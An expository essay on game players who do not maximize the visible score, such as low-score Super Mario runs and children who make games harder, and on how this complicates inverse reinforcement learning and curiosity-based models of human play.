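# Game players who do not maximize the score, and what this means for inferring goals from play

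## Scores, goals and inferring a goal from play

Most games keep a score, and many players are not trying to maximize it. In February 2014 news sites picked up a video in which a YouTube user called NotEntirelySure finishes *Super Mario Bros.*, Nintendo's 8-bit platform game, with only 500 points. Players earn points by stomping on enemies, collecting coins and picking up the mushrooms and flowers that make Mario stronger, so NotEntirelySure did none of these things and kept Mario small throughout. Because unused time also earns points, the player had to wait until the last possible second before grabbing the flagpole at the end of each level, according to Engadget's *An impressively unimpressive completion of Super Mario Bros* (2014).

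In world 8-1, two coins hang above a pit, and crossing without touching them takes a wall jump that an account in *The Lowest Possible Score in Super Mario Bros* describes as frame perfect: the take-off, the length of the button press and the second jump each have to fall within a sixtieth of a second. Somebody who saw only the final score would miss this and take the player for a beginner. There is some doubt about how the player managed the jump. NotEntirelySure recorded the run on an emulator, a program that imitates the original console, and Engadget pointed out that this makes it hard to rule out software help. Such help would cast doubt on the player's skill, but not on the aim of scoring low. Time's *What's Your Lowest Super Mario Bros. Score?* adds that the same player had posted a 600-point run in 2011, and would not have lowered that by 100 points by accident.

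Another player, HappyLee, wrote the aim down. HappyLee submitted a 500-point run to TASVideos, a site for runs that people assemble with software tools, and listed the goals in order: the lowest score, then speed, then entertainment. The submission also explains the number. A player who takes the shortcuts past most of the levels still has to grab five flagpoles, and each is worth at least 100 points. (Viewers were not won over. Only 40% approved, and the site turned the run down, largely because of all the waiting.)

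Players can want something other than what a game rewards, and this matters to anyone who tries to learn about people by watching them play. Psychologists, game companies and machine learning researchers all have records of play, and the easiest assumption is that the players were pursuing the *visible score*, which is whatever the game displays and rewards, including points, loot, levels or a win. There is some reason to assume this. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, reports that Reiner Knizia, a celebrated German designer of board games, regards the scoring system as his most important resource because it creates the players' motivations. Players learn from the scoring system whether to race one another for a resource, cooperate over it or attack.

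### What playing a game involves

*What Is a Game?*, by the philosopher Bernard Suits (1967), helps to explain why a player might turn down an advantage. Suits starts with work, which he treats as looking for the most efficient means to a goal. Golfers seem to do the opposite. Someone who only wanted a small ball in a hole would carry it there and drop it in, but a golfer walks several hundred yards away and hits it with a stick. So perhaps players are people who choose inefficient means on purpose.

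Suits thinks it is close, but wrong, to say that playing a game is choosing to do something inefficiently. Given that they must use a club, golfers try to take as few strokes as possible, and nobody would say that a sloppy golfer is playing more of a game than a careful one. The inefficiency comes from the rules, which forbid easier means. But moral rules often do the same. Suits imagines a man who could save a colleague from murder by shooting the attacker, but refuses because he holds to a rule against killing, and fails to save the colleague. He has given up an efficient means for the sake of a rule, but he is not playing a game. Players, unlike him, accept the rules because the activity could not exist without them. Suits illustrates this with a labyrinth. Someone who just wants to be outside will accept a lift in a friend's helicopter, but someone who wants to get out by way of the labyrinth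 will refuse it.

Suits defines playing a game as trying to bring about a specific state of affairs using only means that the rules permit, where the rules permit fewer means than the player would otherwise have, and the player accepts that limit only because it makes the activity possible. In his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*, he shortens this to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) gives long extracts from the book. Later writers use two of the book's terms. The *prelusory goal* is the state of affairs described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The *lusory attitude* is the player's willing acceptance of the rules.

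On this account a player has three ends at once. The first is to reach a certain state of affairs, the second is to win, which means reaching that state within the rules, and the third is to play, which means trying to win. A person can pursue some of these without the others. Someone who cheats at bridge, for example, is trying to take tricks but not to win in this sense. Suits holds that a person who is really playing must pursue all three.

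The visible score has no fixed place in this scheme. In golf, the number of strokes is part of the definition of winning. *Super Mario Bros.* displays points, but the player can reach the princess with 500 of them or half a million. NotEntirelySure reached her without scoring any avoidable points, which ruled out helpful items like mushrooms. This was a *self-imposed rule*, a restriction that the player adds and the game does not enforce. The run still counts as a game by Suits's definition, though a slightly different one from the game Nintendo sold. NotEntirelySure would be a trifler, Suits's term in *The Grasshopper* for somebody who keeps to the rules and ignores the goal, only if points were the real goal of *Super Mario Bros.* That reading looks forced, because the player was working harder toward a definite end than most people who play for points.

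### Playing to win and playing for the struggle

Suits thought his definition covered all games, but Nguyen agrees with the many critics who object. *Fiasco*, a tabletop storytelling game, and *The Stanley Parable*, a computer game that is almost entirely narrative, seem to involve no obstacles. Nguyen keeps Suits's account as a description of one kind of play and asks what people get out of it. Some want to win, either for its own sake or for what winning brings. Nguyen calls this *achievement play*, and a professional who plays poker for money is an example. Others adopt the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, which he calls *striving play*. One person can do both at the same time. Striving play need not be an end in itself. Someone who runs marathons for their health is a striving player, because the health comes from the running and not from the result.

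Nguyen uses everyday examples to argue that striving play exists. He once took up racquetball with his spouse for health and enjoyment. If a professional had offered free lessons to him alone, an achievement player in his position ought to have accepted. Nguyen thinks it would be quite reasonable to refuse, because the lessons would spoil an evenly balanced match, and refusing is reasonable only if winning was not his purpose in playing. He also describes "stupid games", which are fun only if the players try to win and most fun when they fail. In Twister, for example, the best moment comes when everybody falls over. In another, a party game, players with paper bags on their heads stumble around trying to pull off one another's bags.

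Striving players do care about the score during the game. Nguyen's example is something like a board game in which the winner is whoever collects the most green tokens. Nobody wants the tokens beforehand, but players work hard to get them during the game, then put them away in a plastic bag afterwards. He calls such goals *disposable ends*. Players who kept their wider purpose in view throughout the game would behave oddly, like his friend's ten-year-old son, who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept giving his father cash to keep him in the game. Penguin Random House quotes a *New Yorker* review of Nguyen's later book, *The Score* (2026), that credits him with a distinction between goals and purposes. Roughly, a goal is what a player aims at within the game, and a purpose is the player's reason for playing it.

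A *play log*, a machine record of what players did in a game, may not show whether someone was a striving player or an achievement player. Nguyen (2021), in *The opacity of play*, accepts a point from another philosopher, Stephanie Patridge: a striving player who is fully absorbed in a game should behave exactly as an achievement player would, because both try as hard as they can to win. The difference may show only outside the game, for instance when a professional athlete who is still winning quits because the sport has stopped being enjoyable. Raising the stakes may not reveal the difference either. Adrian Currie, also replying to Nguyen, imagines a rich friend who promises a collection of Fabergé eggs to the winner of the paper-bag game, and everybody stops giggling and starts competing. Nguyen grants that this could happen at a party, but in a serious tournament the absorbed striving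 player is already playing as hard as possible, so the eggs would change nothing.

In friendlier settings, a player's purpose does affect their moves. When a newcomer to a board game makes a ruinous mistake in the opening, Nguyen will usually ignore it, because exploiting it would gain him little and make the rest of the game miserable for the newcomer. An analyst who had only the game log would see a missed opportunity.

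Egerton (2025), in *The Gamification of Games and Inhibited Play*, argues that there is more to play than achievement and striving. In *roleplay*, people enjoy taking on a character. Egerton imagines a player of *Grand Theft Auto III* who wastes scarce ammunition on wrecking sports cars because they see their character as representing the exploited working classes. In *authorial play*, people enjoy finding out what they can make happen. Egerton's imagined example is a *Civilization VI* player who declares war on every other civilisation at once after a run of disasters. Anyone who has watched friends play will probably recognise these cases. Such players wreck their own chances during the game, which Nguyen's fully absorbed striving player has no reason to do, so their motives should be easier to detect in a log.

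### Working back from behaviour to a reward function

Machine learning researchers represent what an agent, such as a game player, wants as a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. A *policy* describes which actions the agent takes in each situation, and how often. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function and a computer searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), a researcher starts with recorded behaviour and infers a reward function that could explain it. The *demonstrator* is the person or program that produced the behaviour.

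The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses a driving example in which an expert supplies some routes through a city, but nobody has written down what makes a route good. It also warns that several reward functions may lead to the same best behaviour. If a ring road is both fast and free of traffic lights, a driver who always takes it may like speed or may dislike traffic lights, and the routes alone will not show which.

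Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how much this matters depends on what the researcher wants from IRL. An engineer who wants a robot to copy the driver need not care whether the inferred reward matches what the driver wanted, as long as the copying works, but the match matters a great deal to someone who wants to understand the driver. Research on why people play as they do mostly aims at that kind of understanding.

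To get from behaviour to reward at all, researchers need a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how wants turn into actions. The simplest is that people always do what is best by their own lights. Skalse and Abate call this often unrealistic, since people make mistakes and have limited information and limited powers of thought. A common alternative is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which people choose better actions more often, but not always:

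P(a) ∝ exp(β·Q(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the player chooses action a. Q(a) is the value of that action to the player, meaning the reward it brings now plus the reward the player could collect afterwards by playing well, with later reward counting somewhat less. The formula raises e, about 2.718, to the power β·Q(a) for every available action, then scales the results to add up to 1. The parameter β measures how reliably the player picks the better action.

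Suppose a player who likes points comes to a fork. The left path has a coin on it, the right path has nothing, and the paths are otherwise the same. Let the left path have value 1 and the right path value 0. If β is 0, the player chooses each path half the time. If β is 1, the odds of taking the coin are about 2.7 to 1, so the player takes it 73% of the time. If β is 3, the odds are about 20 to 1, and the player takes it 95% of the time.

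IRL runs this calculation backwards. A researcher who sees the player take the coin 95 times in 100 can conclude that the coin is worth something to the player. It is harder to establish how much, because only β multiplied by the difference in value affects the choices. A careful player who mildly likes coins (β of 3, a difference of 1) will take the coin as often as a careless player who loves them (β of 1, a difference of 3). Researchers call this a question of *identifiability*, meaning whether any amount of data could single out one reward function. The problem has much worse forms, and computer scientists have proved that some of them cannot be solved by any amount of observation.

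The formula also assumes that mistakes are slips, which happen at random and less often when they are more serious. A player who has misunderstood the game may make the same wrong choice every time, and no positive value of β describes that. This kind of mismatch between a method's assumptions and the demonstrator's behavior is called *misspecification*.

### Three uses of the score

Researchers who study play can use the visible score in three separate ways, and a wrong assumption about what players want causes different problems in each.

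One use of the score is as the player's assumed goal. This is convenient for a researcher studying players' skill, beliefs or errors, because any missed points must then be explained by something other than the goal. At the fork, for example, a low-score player might take the coin only 5 times in 100. A researcher who leaves the value of the coin open will conclude that the player wants to avoid it. A researcher who has fixed its value at 1 can only adjust β, and the best fit is then β = 0, which describes a player pressing buttons at random, even though this player may be able to time a jump to a sixtieth of a second.

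Researchers can also use the score to rank demonstrations. Some methods learn a reward function from recordings of uneven quality, and they require information about which recordings are better. Sorting by final score is easy and usually sensible. But a coin in *Super Mario Bros.* is worth 200 points, so a child who collects three coins and then falls down a hole finishes with 600, ahead of NotEntirelySure. A method that relies on this ranking will wrongly treat the child as the better player.

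Researchers also use the score as an answer key. They hide it from the learning method, let the method infer a reward function from the recorded play, and then check how well the result agrees with the score. This is a fair test when the demonstrator is a program that engineers successfully trained to maximise the score, because the score then explains the behaviour. With human demonstrators, it is less clear what a good or bad result means. A method that correctly inferred that NotEntirelySure was avoiding points would do very badly on this test, because its reward function would disagree with the score at almost every coin.

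### Four explanations for missed points

A player who misses points does not necessarily want something else. A stranger who walks past a coin may have a different aim, like NotEntirelySure, but at least three other explanations fit a player who wants only points. The coin may hang over a pit, and the stranger may lack the skill for the jump. The stranger may have a false belief, for instance that coins are traps. Or the stranger may be exploring, giving up one coin now to look for a hidden room with fifty of them.

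Exploration is the easiest of these to mistake for a different aim. Q includes later reward as well as immediate reward, so a player who skips a coin to reach a larger reward they know about is still pursuing the score. But a player might also skip the coin to look for a hidden room that may not exist. If it doesn't, a researcher who computes Q from a complete map of the level will count the detour as a mistake, although it may have been a sensible gamble for someone without the map.

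The explanations predict different behavior. A player who lacks skill should still take the easy coins, and should take more of the hard ones with practice. A player who holds a false belief should give it up once someone corrects it. A player who is exploring to score more later should explore less as they learn the level, and their score should rise. A player with a different aim can keep passing up coins despite practice, correction and knowledge of the level. NotEntirelySure plainly knew the scoring rules, since waiting out the clock depends on them. Lack of skill does not explain why the player avoided coins within easy reach. The player was not exploring to score more later either, because the final score fell between 2011 and 2014.

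Few cases are that clear, because most players do not state their goal in a video title. The same test applies to all of them, from children playing a tossing game to adults playing Atari. The explanations can also overlap. A player who avoids a difficult jump may be bad at jumping and may also dislike the frustration of trying, and that dislike is part of what the player wants. A player who explores in order to score later still wants points, but one who keeps exploring when there is plainly nothing left to gain from it seems to want the exploration itself.

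## Children who make a game harder for fun

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by telling players what to aim for and then seeing how they set up the game. Chu, Rule, Goddu and colleagues did this in two experiments with 124 children aged 5 to 10, reported in December 2025. They asked the children to choose eight settings for Beach Bowling, a tossing game in which players try to knock down blocks, with the aim of either winning stickers or having fun. Four of the settings affected the chance of winning and four did not.

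In the first experiment, 80 children chose game settings both for winning and for having fun. On a scale from 1 (easiest) to 3 (hardest), the settings that mattered for winning averaged 1.67 when the children aimed to win and 2.06 when they aimed to have fun. Fifty-four children (67.5%) chose a harder game for fun than for winning.

A child who answers the same questions twice may guess that the adult expects two different answers. The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 44 children only one aim. The result was much the same, with averages of 1.66 for winning and 2.17 for fun. These children had already tried the game at a medium setting. Compared with that, the fun group moved 0.30 toward harder and the winning group 0.47 toward easier. (These shifts do not equal the averages minus 2, so they evidently rest on a different calculation.)

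The four settings that made no difference to winning served as a check, because they should have changed too if the word "fun" simply made children answer differently. Goddu, Rule and colleagues had already run a smaller study of this kind in *Fun isn't easy*, asking 37 children aged 4 to 10 how they would set up a bowling game. The gap between answers for fun and answers for winning averaged 0.33 on questions that affected winning and 0.03 on the others. Age did not predict the size of either gap.

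Assigning children an aim helps to rule out some other explanations for missed points. A child who misunderstood which settings were harder should have made the same mistake when playing for stickers. But the children playing for stickers picked easier settings, so on the whole they could tell which were harder. Lack of skill is not a good explanation either, because choosing a setting does not require a good throw.

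Exploration is harder to dismiss. Goddu and colleagues suggest that play is driven by "competence-based curiosity", meaning that children want to find out what they can do. A child who hits the blocks every time learns little about their own abilities. A child who makes the game harder might value that knowledge for its own sake or expect it to help them win later, and would choose the same settings in either case.

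### What an observer would conclude

Suppose an observer sees only the settings that children chose for fun and assumes that every child wants to win. The observer models the children as Boltzmann-rational and assumes that each step up in difficulty lowers a setting's value by 1.

This works reasonably well for the children in the first experiment when they were choosing settings to win. Their average of 1.67 gives a β of about 0.5, which corresponds to choosing the easy setting 51% of the time, the medium one 31% and the hard one 18%. It works poorly for the settings they chose for fun, which averaged 2.06. Random choices would average 2.00, and no positive β fits the children's choices better than β = 0, so the observer will conclude that they were choosing at random and perhaps did not know which settings made the game easier. But the same 80 children had shown that they knew this when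 the aim was stickers.

When the children finally got to play, all of them tried to knock down the blocks, which suggests that they didn't want to lose, even though 2.06 is slightly on the hard side. This looks more like what Nguyen calls striving play, or trying to win for the sake of the struggle. A recording of the throws alone would show children trying to hit blocks whether they cared about winning or about the struggle, which is one reason a player's choice of settings may be useful evidence for a learning method.

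It is less certain how much the children liked difficulty. When the researchers asked, the children said that the difficulty settings did not matter for fun. They may have been unable to explain their own choices, or they may have meant it and stopped making the game easy once there were no stickers to win. Children who were indifferent to difficulty would also average about 2.00, so the first experiment is better evidence that they gave up an advantage than that they wanted a challenge. The shift toward harder settings in the second experiment more strongly suggests that they liked difficulty.

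The choices were also mostly hypothetical, so a child could usually ask for a hard game without having to play it. When the researchers asked whether they would rather play for fun or to win, the children split about evenly. The experiments therefore show that children choose differently when an adult gives them a different aim, but not how often they would adopt that aim on their own.

### Taking the long way round

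Children also make tasks harder when they have to do the extra work themselves. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, gave 38 four- and five-year-olds two errands in two rooms. One room had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils stuck to the wall, some so high that a child had to jump to reach them. The other had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral of coloured dots on the carpet. For one errand, the experimenter said she needed the object and asked for help, while for the other she suggested that the child play a game to get it.

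When helping, 18% of the children did something needlessly difficult, such as reaching for a pencil on the wall, compared with 66% when playing. The difference was clearest with the stickers. All 19 children who were helping went straight to the box, while 12 of the 19 who were playing took a detour or made the trip harder in some other way. With the pencils, the difference was in the same direction but too small to be statistically reliable by itself, because seven of the 19 helpers also reached for a pencil on the wall. The overall difference also appeared when Chu and Schulz looked only at each child's first errand, so it did not depend on children comparing the two requests.

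Chu and Schulz call this behaviour *conditionally rational*: the children made the task harder than it needed to be, but did the harder task efficiently, much as Suits's careful golfers do. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who did not run straight to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child went round five times, and at one point took the stickers, then put them back for another lap.

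A low β does not explain the detours well. A child who wanted only the stickers and was careless about getting them might wander anywhere on the carpet, but would be very unlikely to follow the dots all the way round even once, and six children did it twice. This pattern is evidence that the detours were deliberate.

Chu and Schulz also tested whether children knew which option was easier. Children had to find a ball or a button that played music, and could begin with a small search area (one drawer, or a toy with two buttons) or a large one (twelve drawers, or a toy with eight buttons). When four- and five-year-olds needed the ball or the music to make another toy work, only 23% began with the large area, and 25% did in a repeat of the experiment. In a game of hide-and-seek, 60% chose the large area the first time and 75% in the repeat. Because 60% is not reliably more than half, the evidence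 that children prefer a longer search is weaker than the evidence that they choose differently in the two situations. Some children may also have chosen the large area because hide-and-seek with a single drawer is not much of a game.

Before the children began the hide-and-seek search, the experimenter asked which area would be easier if they really wanted to find the target. Of those who had chosen the large area, 63% in the first experiment and 70% in the second correctly named the small one. Misunderstanding could explain why some of the others chose the large area, but not why most of the children did.

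Three-year-olds also tended to choose the large area in play (76%), but 59% of them chose it even when they needed the target for something else, and only 41% could say which area was easier. Perhaps they were treating everything as play, as Chu and Schulz suggest, or perhaps they did not understand that a smaller area is quicker to search. Their choices in the game look just like those of the older children but are much weaker evidence that they wanted a harder game.

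Both sets of experiments are also open to doubt because the adults used words like "play", "game" and "fun". Chu and Schulz accept that their results might partly reflect what children think "play" and "game" mean. A child who knows that games usually have obstacles may supply one because an adult has asked for a game. They think this is unlikely to fully explain the results, because the children made up their own constraints, like walking the spiral backwards, without being told to.

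It is also unclear what the children enjoyed. Chu and Schulz point out that few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for pleasure, so a liking for effort in general does not explain why they made the game harder. The children may have enjoyed choosing the extra effort themselves. Chu and Schulz also suggest that people find it rewarding to invent problems and think them through, whether or not they learn anything useful about the world. This differs from competence-based curiosity, in which children seek information about their own abilities.

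There is some evidence that children keep track of those abilities. The Brown Daily Herald's *Children seek further challenges when they succeed on difficult tasks* describes an experiment in which 5- to 7-year-olds built a toy machine out of gears, choosing between easy and hard instructions at each step. Children who succeeded with hard instructions were more likely to choose hard ones again, while success with easy instructions made no apparent difference. But the children were working toward a finished toy, so the experiment does not show that they found the hard instructions more fun.

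These accounts predict different behavior over time. A child who is curious about their own ability should lose interest in a hard setting once they know how well they can do on it, while a child who likes the struggle may keep choosing it. An observer cannot tell the two apart from one round of choices, even after correctly ruling out a simple wish to win.

### Difficulty and enjoyment in adults

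Adults also seem to enjoy games they might lose. Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi (2012), in *The Importance of Challenge for the Enjoyment of Intrinsically Motivated, Goal-Directed Activities*, studied people playing chess online. According to Pursuit of Happiness' *Comprehensive review of each key study*, the sample was 121 adults, 14 of whom dropped out, and participants completed a survey after each game for two weeks. The players enjoyed games against stronger opponents more than games against weaker ones, and close games more than one-sided ones.

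*Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*, by Lomas, Patel and colleagues, describes the chess study's method and reports that players enjoyed games most when their opponent had a higher rating than they did, but not too much higher. Players also enjoyed close games more, regardless of who won. An observer who assumed that these players wanted only to win would expect them to prefer the weakest opponents they could find.

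The chess study measured enjoyment, while a later experiment by Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and a third colleague looked at which game people chose to play next. Jarrett (2015), in *Why the risk of losing is more fun than an easy win*, reports that students played two sword-fighting games on a Nintendo Wii. They thought they were playing the computer, but their opponent was a researcher hiding nearby who had practised enough to control how close each contest was. Every student won one game easily and the other narrowly. When there was time for one more, 69% chose the game they had won narrowly. Those who chose the easy one had tended to say that they were more concerned about performing well, so "wants to win" may have been a fair description of them.

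Other studies cast doubt on a general preference for moderate difficulty. Lomas and colleagues varied the difficulty of an online maths game in which players blow up ships by estimating positions on a number line. In their first experiment, with 10,478 game sessions, players hit the smallest targets 29% of the time and the largest 63% of the time, and made 34% more attempts with the largest. A second, bigger experiment included much easier versions, and people still played longer in almost all cases when the game was easier. But most of this play took place during school hours, and time spent on a school website is an imperfect measure of fun. Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi themselves found that the link between challenge and enjoyment depends on whether people are doing something for its own sake.

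Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, used a computer opponent to control how difficult a tactical game was relative to each player's skill. Among 311 participants, the balance between difficulty and skill had no significant effect on enjoyment or engagement. The participants did not notice that the opponent was adjusting to them, which may matter because someone who picks a strong chess opponent or takes the long way round a spiral knows they are doing something hard.

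In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz found more support for moderate difficulty in players' ratings of levels from the puzzle game *Robozzle*, the racing game *Trackmania*, and *Super Mario Maker*, in which people build and share their own Mario levels. Players rated levels of intermediate difficulty highest in all three games. In *Super Mario Maker*, where the researchers could measure difficulty by how many players failed to finish, people also liked very easy levels more than slightly harder ones, and preferred levels that were about as hard as their creators had indicated. Brändle and colleagues think that players may enjoy success as well as learning, though the *Super Mario Maker* ratings don't show whether players liked succeeding or liked easy levels.

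## Exploration in Atari games, Minecraft and Little Alchemy

Children may make a game harder out of curiosity, but this is difficult to tell apart from a wish to do better later, partly because "curiosity" covers different motives. A curious player may want to see new things, understand how the game works, or be able to do more in it. Researchers who build programs that explore have had to write each of these motives as a formula, and some have since applied the formulas to people.

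### Three measures of curiosity

*Input entropy* measures how varied a player's experience is. If p(s) is the share of time that the player spends looking at screen s, then

H = −Σ p(s) ln p(s)

A player who divides their time equally among four screens has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. One who spends 97% of the time on one screen and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of about 0.17. Entropy measures only variety, so someone watching television static would score extremely high. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) calls this the "noisy TV problem": programs that seek novelty can get stuck on random images they cannot master.

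*Information gain* measures how much a player has learned about the way the game works:

I = H(rules) − H(rules | experience)

H(rules) is the player's uncertainty, before playing, about what each action leads to, and H(rules | experience) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a door could lead to any of four rooms, opening it once removes ln 4 of uncertainty, and opening it again removes none if it always leads to the same room.

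*Empowerment* measures how much influence a player has over what happens next:

E = H(a | s) − H(a | s, s′)

Here a is the player's action, s is the screen before it and s′ is the screen after it. H(a | s) measures how hard it is to guess the action from the earlier screen alone, and H(a | s, s′) measures how hard it is with both screens. Suppose a player presses left and right equally often. If the buttons move the character to different places, the next screen shows which one the player pressed, and empowerment is ln 2, or about 0.69. If neither button works, empowerment is zero. Television static doesn't add to empowerment, because the player has no effect on it.

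As a player gets to know a game, information gain can fall while empowerment stays the same. Someone who knows exactly what every lever in a room does learns nothing more by pulling them, but still has as much influence as before.

### Comparing curious programs with people

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) tested whether programs that rate highly on these measures also play more like people. They used three Atari games and a Minecraft task. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break blocks. In *Seaquest*, a submarine fights off sharks and picks up divers, and in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an explorer crosses rooms full of traps to find keys and open doors. The Minecraft task gives points for chopping wood, but players can wander freely.

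Seven programs, or *agents*, played the Atari games. One pressed buttons at random, one did nothing, and one learned to maximize the score. The other four each used one of two methods of artificial curiosity, which reward an agent for reaching things it cannot yet predict. Each method had one version that also received the score as a reward and one that did not. Five of the seven also played Minecraft, bringing the total to 26 pairs of agent and game.

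To compare the agents with people, Matusch and his co-authors shrank every screen to an eight-by-eight grid with four shades of grey, so that nearly identical screens would count as the same. They defined *human similarity* as the number of different screens that both the agent and the human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with human similarity across the 26 pairs. The correlation was 0.89 for input entropy, 0.79 for information gain, 0.67 for the score and 0.66 for empowerment. They therefore recommend curiosity over the score as a goal for agents meant to behave like human players.

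One reason to be careful with this result is that an overlap measure can give an agent a higher score just because it sees more screens. Suppose a person sees 1,000 screens. One agent also sees 1,000, including 100 of the person's, so its similarity is 100 out of 1,900, or 5%. Another sees 5,000, including 500 of the person's, so its similarity is 500 out of 5,500, or 9%. The person saw only a tenth of each agent's screens, but the second agent looks more human. Input entropy also tends to rise with the number of screens, which may partly explain its correlation with human similarity.

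The individual results raise more doubts. In *Seaquest*, the agent that pressed buttons at random was about twice as similar to human players as the agent trained to maximize the score (0.0031 against 0.0015), though it earned only a fifth as many points. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy and information gain, probably because swinging the camera produces many different-looking screens. The overlap with human play was also tiny. Even in *Breakout*, where it was largest, the closest agents reached only 3.5%, partly because each agent played about 400 times as many frames as the people did.

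Matusch and colleagues also tried a second definition of similarity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which accounts for how often each screen appears. With this definition, the correlation for input entropy fell a little, to 0.77, while the correlation for the score fell from 0.67 to 0.26. This supports their view that the score is a poor guide to human play, but the size of the gap between the two correlations depends heavily on the definition.

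The agent that does nothing creates another problem. It sees almost nothing and earns nothing, so it comes last or nearly last on every measure in every game. With only seven agents per game, one such case can make almost any two measures look closely related. The last column below leaves this agent out and recalculates the Atari correlations from the values that Matusch and colleagues published. (Minecraft is missing because they rounded its similarity values too heavily for this.)

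| Measure | Correlation with human similarity, all 26 pairs | Average over the three Atari games | Atari average without the do-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.89 | about 0.49 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.79 | about 0.48 |
| Score | 0.67 | 0.60 | about 0.57 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.64 | about −0.29 |

Among agents that press buttons, the score does at least as well as any measure of curiosity. The change is largest in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the correlation for input entropy drops from 0.83 to about 0.05 and the correlation for the score rises from 0.69 to about 0.96. Six agents per game are too few to show that the score is the better guide, and one very successful agent accounts for most of the *Montezuma's Revenge* result. But the original ranking seems to be due largely to the difference between agents that play and agents that don't.

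Even a solid correlation would not show what the players wanted. Matusch and his co-authors acknowledge that they did not know what instructions the human players had received. The Atari recordings came from *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), which recorded four amateurs who already knew the games. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, partly to help people play as well as possible. With these pauses, the players matched or beat world records in eight of the collection's twenty games and reached the maximum of 864 points in *Breakout*.

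The Minecraft players were also working on set tasks, and *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) reports that most of the recordings were expert-level. For people like these, the score is a reasonable guess at the goal, which also matters for Atari experiments that infer a reward from play and check it against the score. These players may have seen many screens simply because they were good. Someone who survives longer in *Seaquest* meets more sharks, and a player has to enter new rooms to get far in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

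### Taking the score away

A better way to find out whether people explore for the sake of exploring is to watch them play without a visible score. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over play *Crafter*, a simple game resembling Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. A short video taught the players the controls, but nobody gave them a goal. To judge how well each person explored, the researchers used a hidden list of milestones that covered every meaningful change a player could make.

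People with higher input entropy and empowerment reached more milestones, but information gain was not clearly related to milestones. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that information gain showed no clear link because a player can learn a lot by trying actions that turn out to do nothing. Input entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Perhaps players begin by looking around and later concentrate on what they can control.

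This still doesn't show that players wanted variety or control. Players can make the milestones happen, so those who reach more of them will tend to have more influence over the game, whatever their reasons. Most of the children (77%) and about half of the adults had also played Minecraft, and may have carried over its goals. Players' remarks to themselves are sometimes more revealing. One wondered aloud, "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die". An observer who assumed that everyone wanted to survive would have blamed that death on a lack of skill.

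Other recent research records human exploration mainly as a benchmark for AI. *DiG-bench* (2026) had people try to work out games without being told the rules or the goal, but used the results only to confirm that humans could beat the games.

### Little Alchemy 2

The largest study of exploration without a score uses *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game that awards no points. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, lava and sea make primordial soup, and persistent players can eventually make a human, a ninja or cookie dough. There are 720 elements to find, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, a little over 1%.

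Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed 4,691,033 combinations tried by 29,493 players over three weeks in 2019. On average, a player tried 158 combinations and found 51 elements. Sixteen players tried more than 10,000 combinations, and nine found every element.

The researchers compared two main explanations of what players try next. In the uncertainty model, players favour elements they have not used much. In the empowerment model, they favour combinations likely to produce an element that leads to many others. This version of empowerment is simpler than the formula given earlier because it only counts possibilities. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 other elements, while combining life with space makes an alien, which leads only to a UFO. Players do not know these numbers in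 advance, so Brändle and her co-authors trained neural networks to estimate which combinations would work and what they would produce, as a stand-in for people's common sense.

They then tested how well each model could distinguish the combination a player chose from a random one that the player could have chosen instead. Both models helped, with coefficients of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty, where zero would mean no help. The uncertainty result is less reliable because the method could not fully distinguish uncertainty-seeking from random choice. Players' tendency to reuse whatever they had just used had a larger coefficient, 1.76, partly because elements stay in the work area after a failed attempt. Accounting for this tendency left the empowerment coefficient almost unchanged, at 0.40.

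Players may simply want combinations that work. This aim overlaps with seeking empowerment, because a failed combination produces nothing and so cannot be empowering. To separate the two, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with alternatives that would also have succeeded, and failures only with other failures. Empowerment still predicted what players chose, but with a coefficient of just 0.08. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.38, because the check used the game's true recipes instead of the networks' estimates, but it suggests that much of the apparent preference for empowerment was a preference for combinations that work.

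Players were more likely to continue if they had recently made something with many uses, but recent success in itself made them slightly more likely to quit. The researchers suggest that people like to stop after a success.

To test whether players were looking ahead, the researchers built two smaller games with identical recipes. *Tiny Alchemy* had ordinary names and pictures, while *Tiny Pixels* had scrambled pictures and meaningless names such as "Vode" and "Phrime". In *Tiny Alchemy*, 97 people found an average of 89 elements, and empowerment again predicted their choices (0.30). In *Tiny Pixels*, where players could not guess what an element might be good for, 98 people found an average of 28 and showed no sign of seeking empowerment (−0.05). This difference is strong evidence that players of the ordinary version used their knowledge of the world to pick promising elements.

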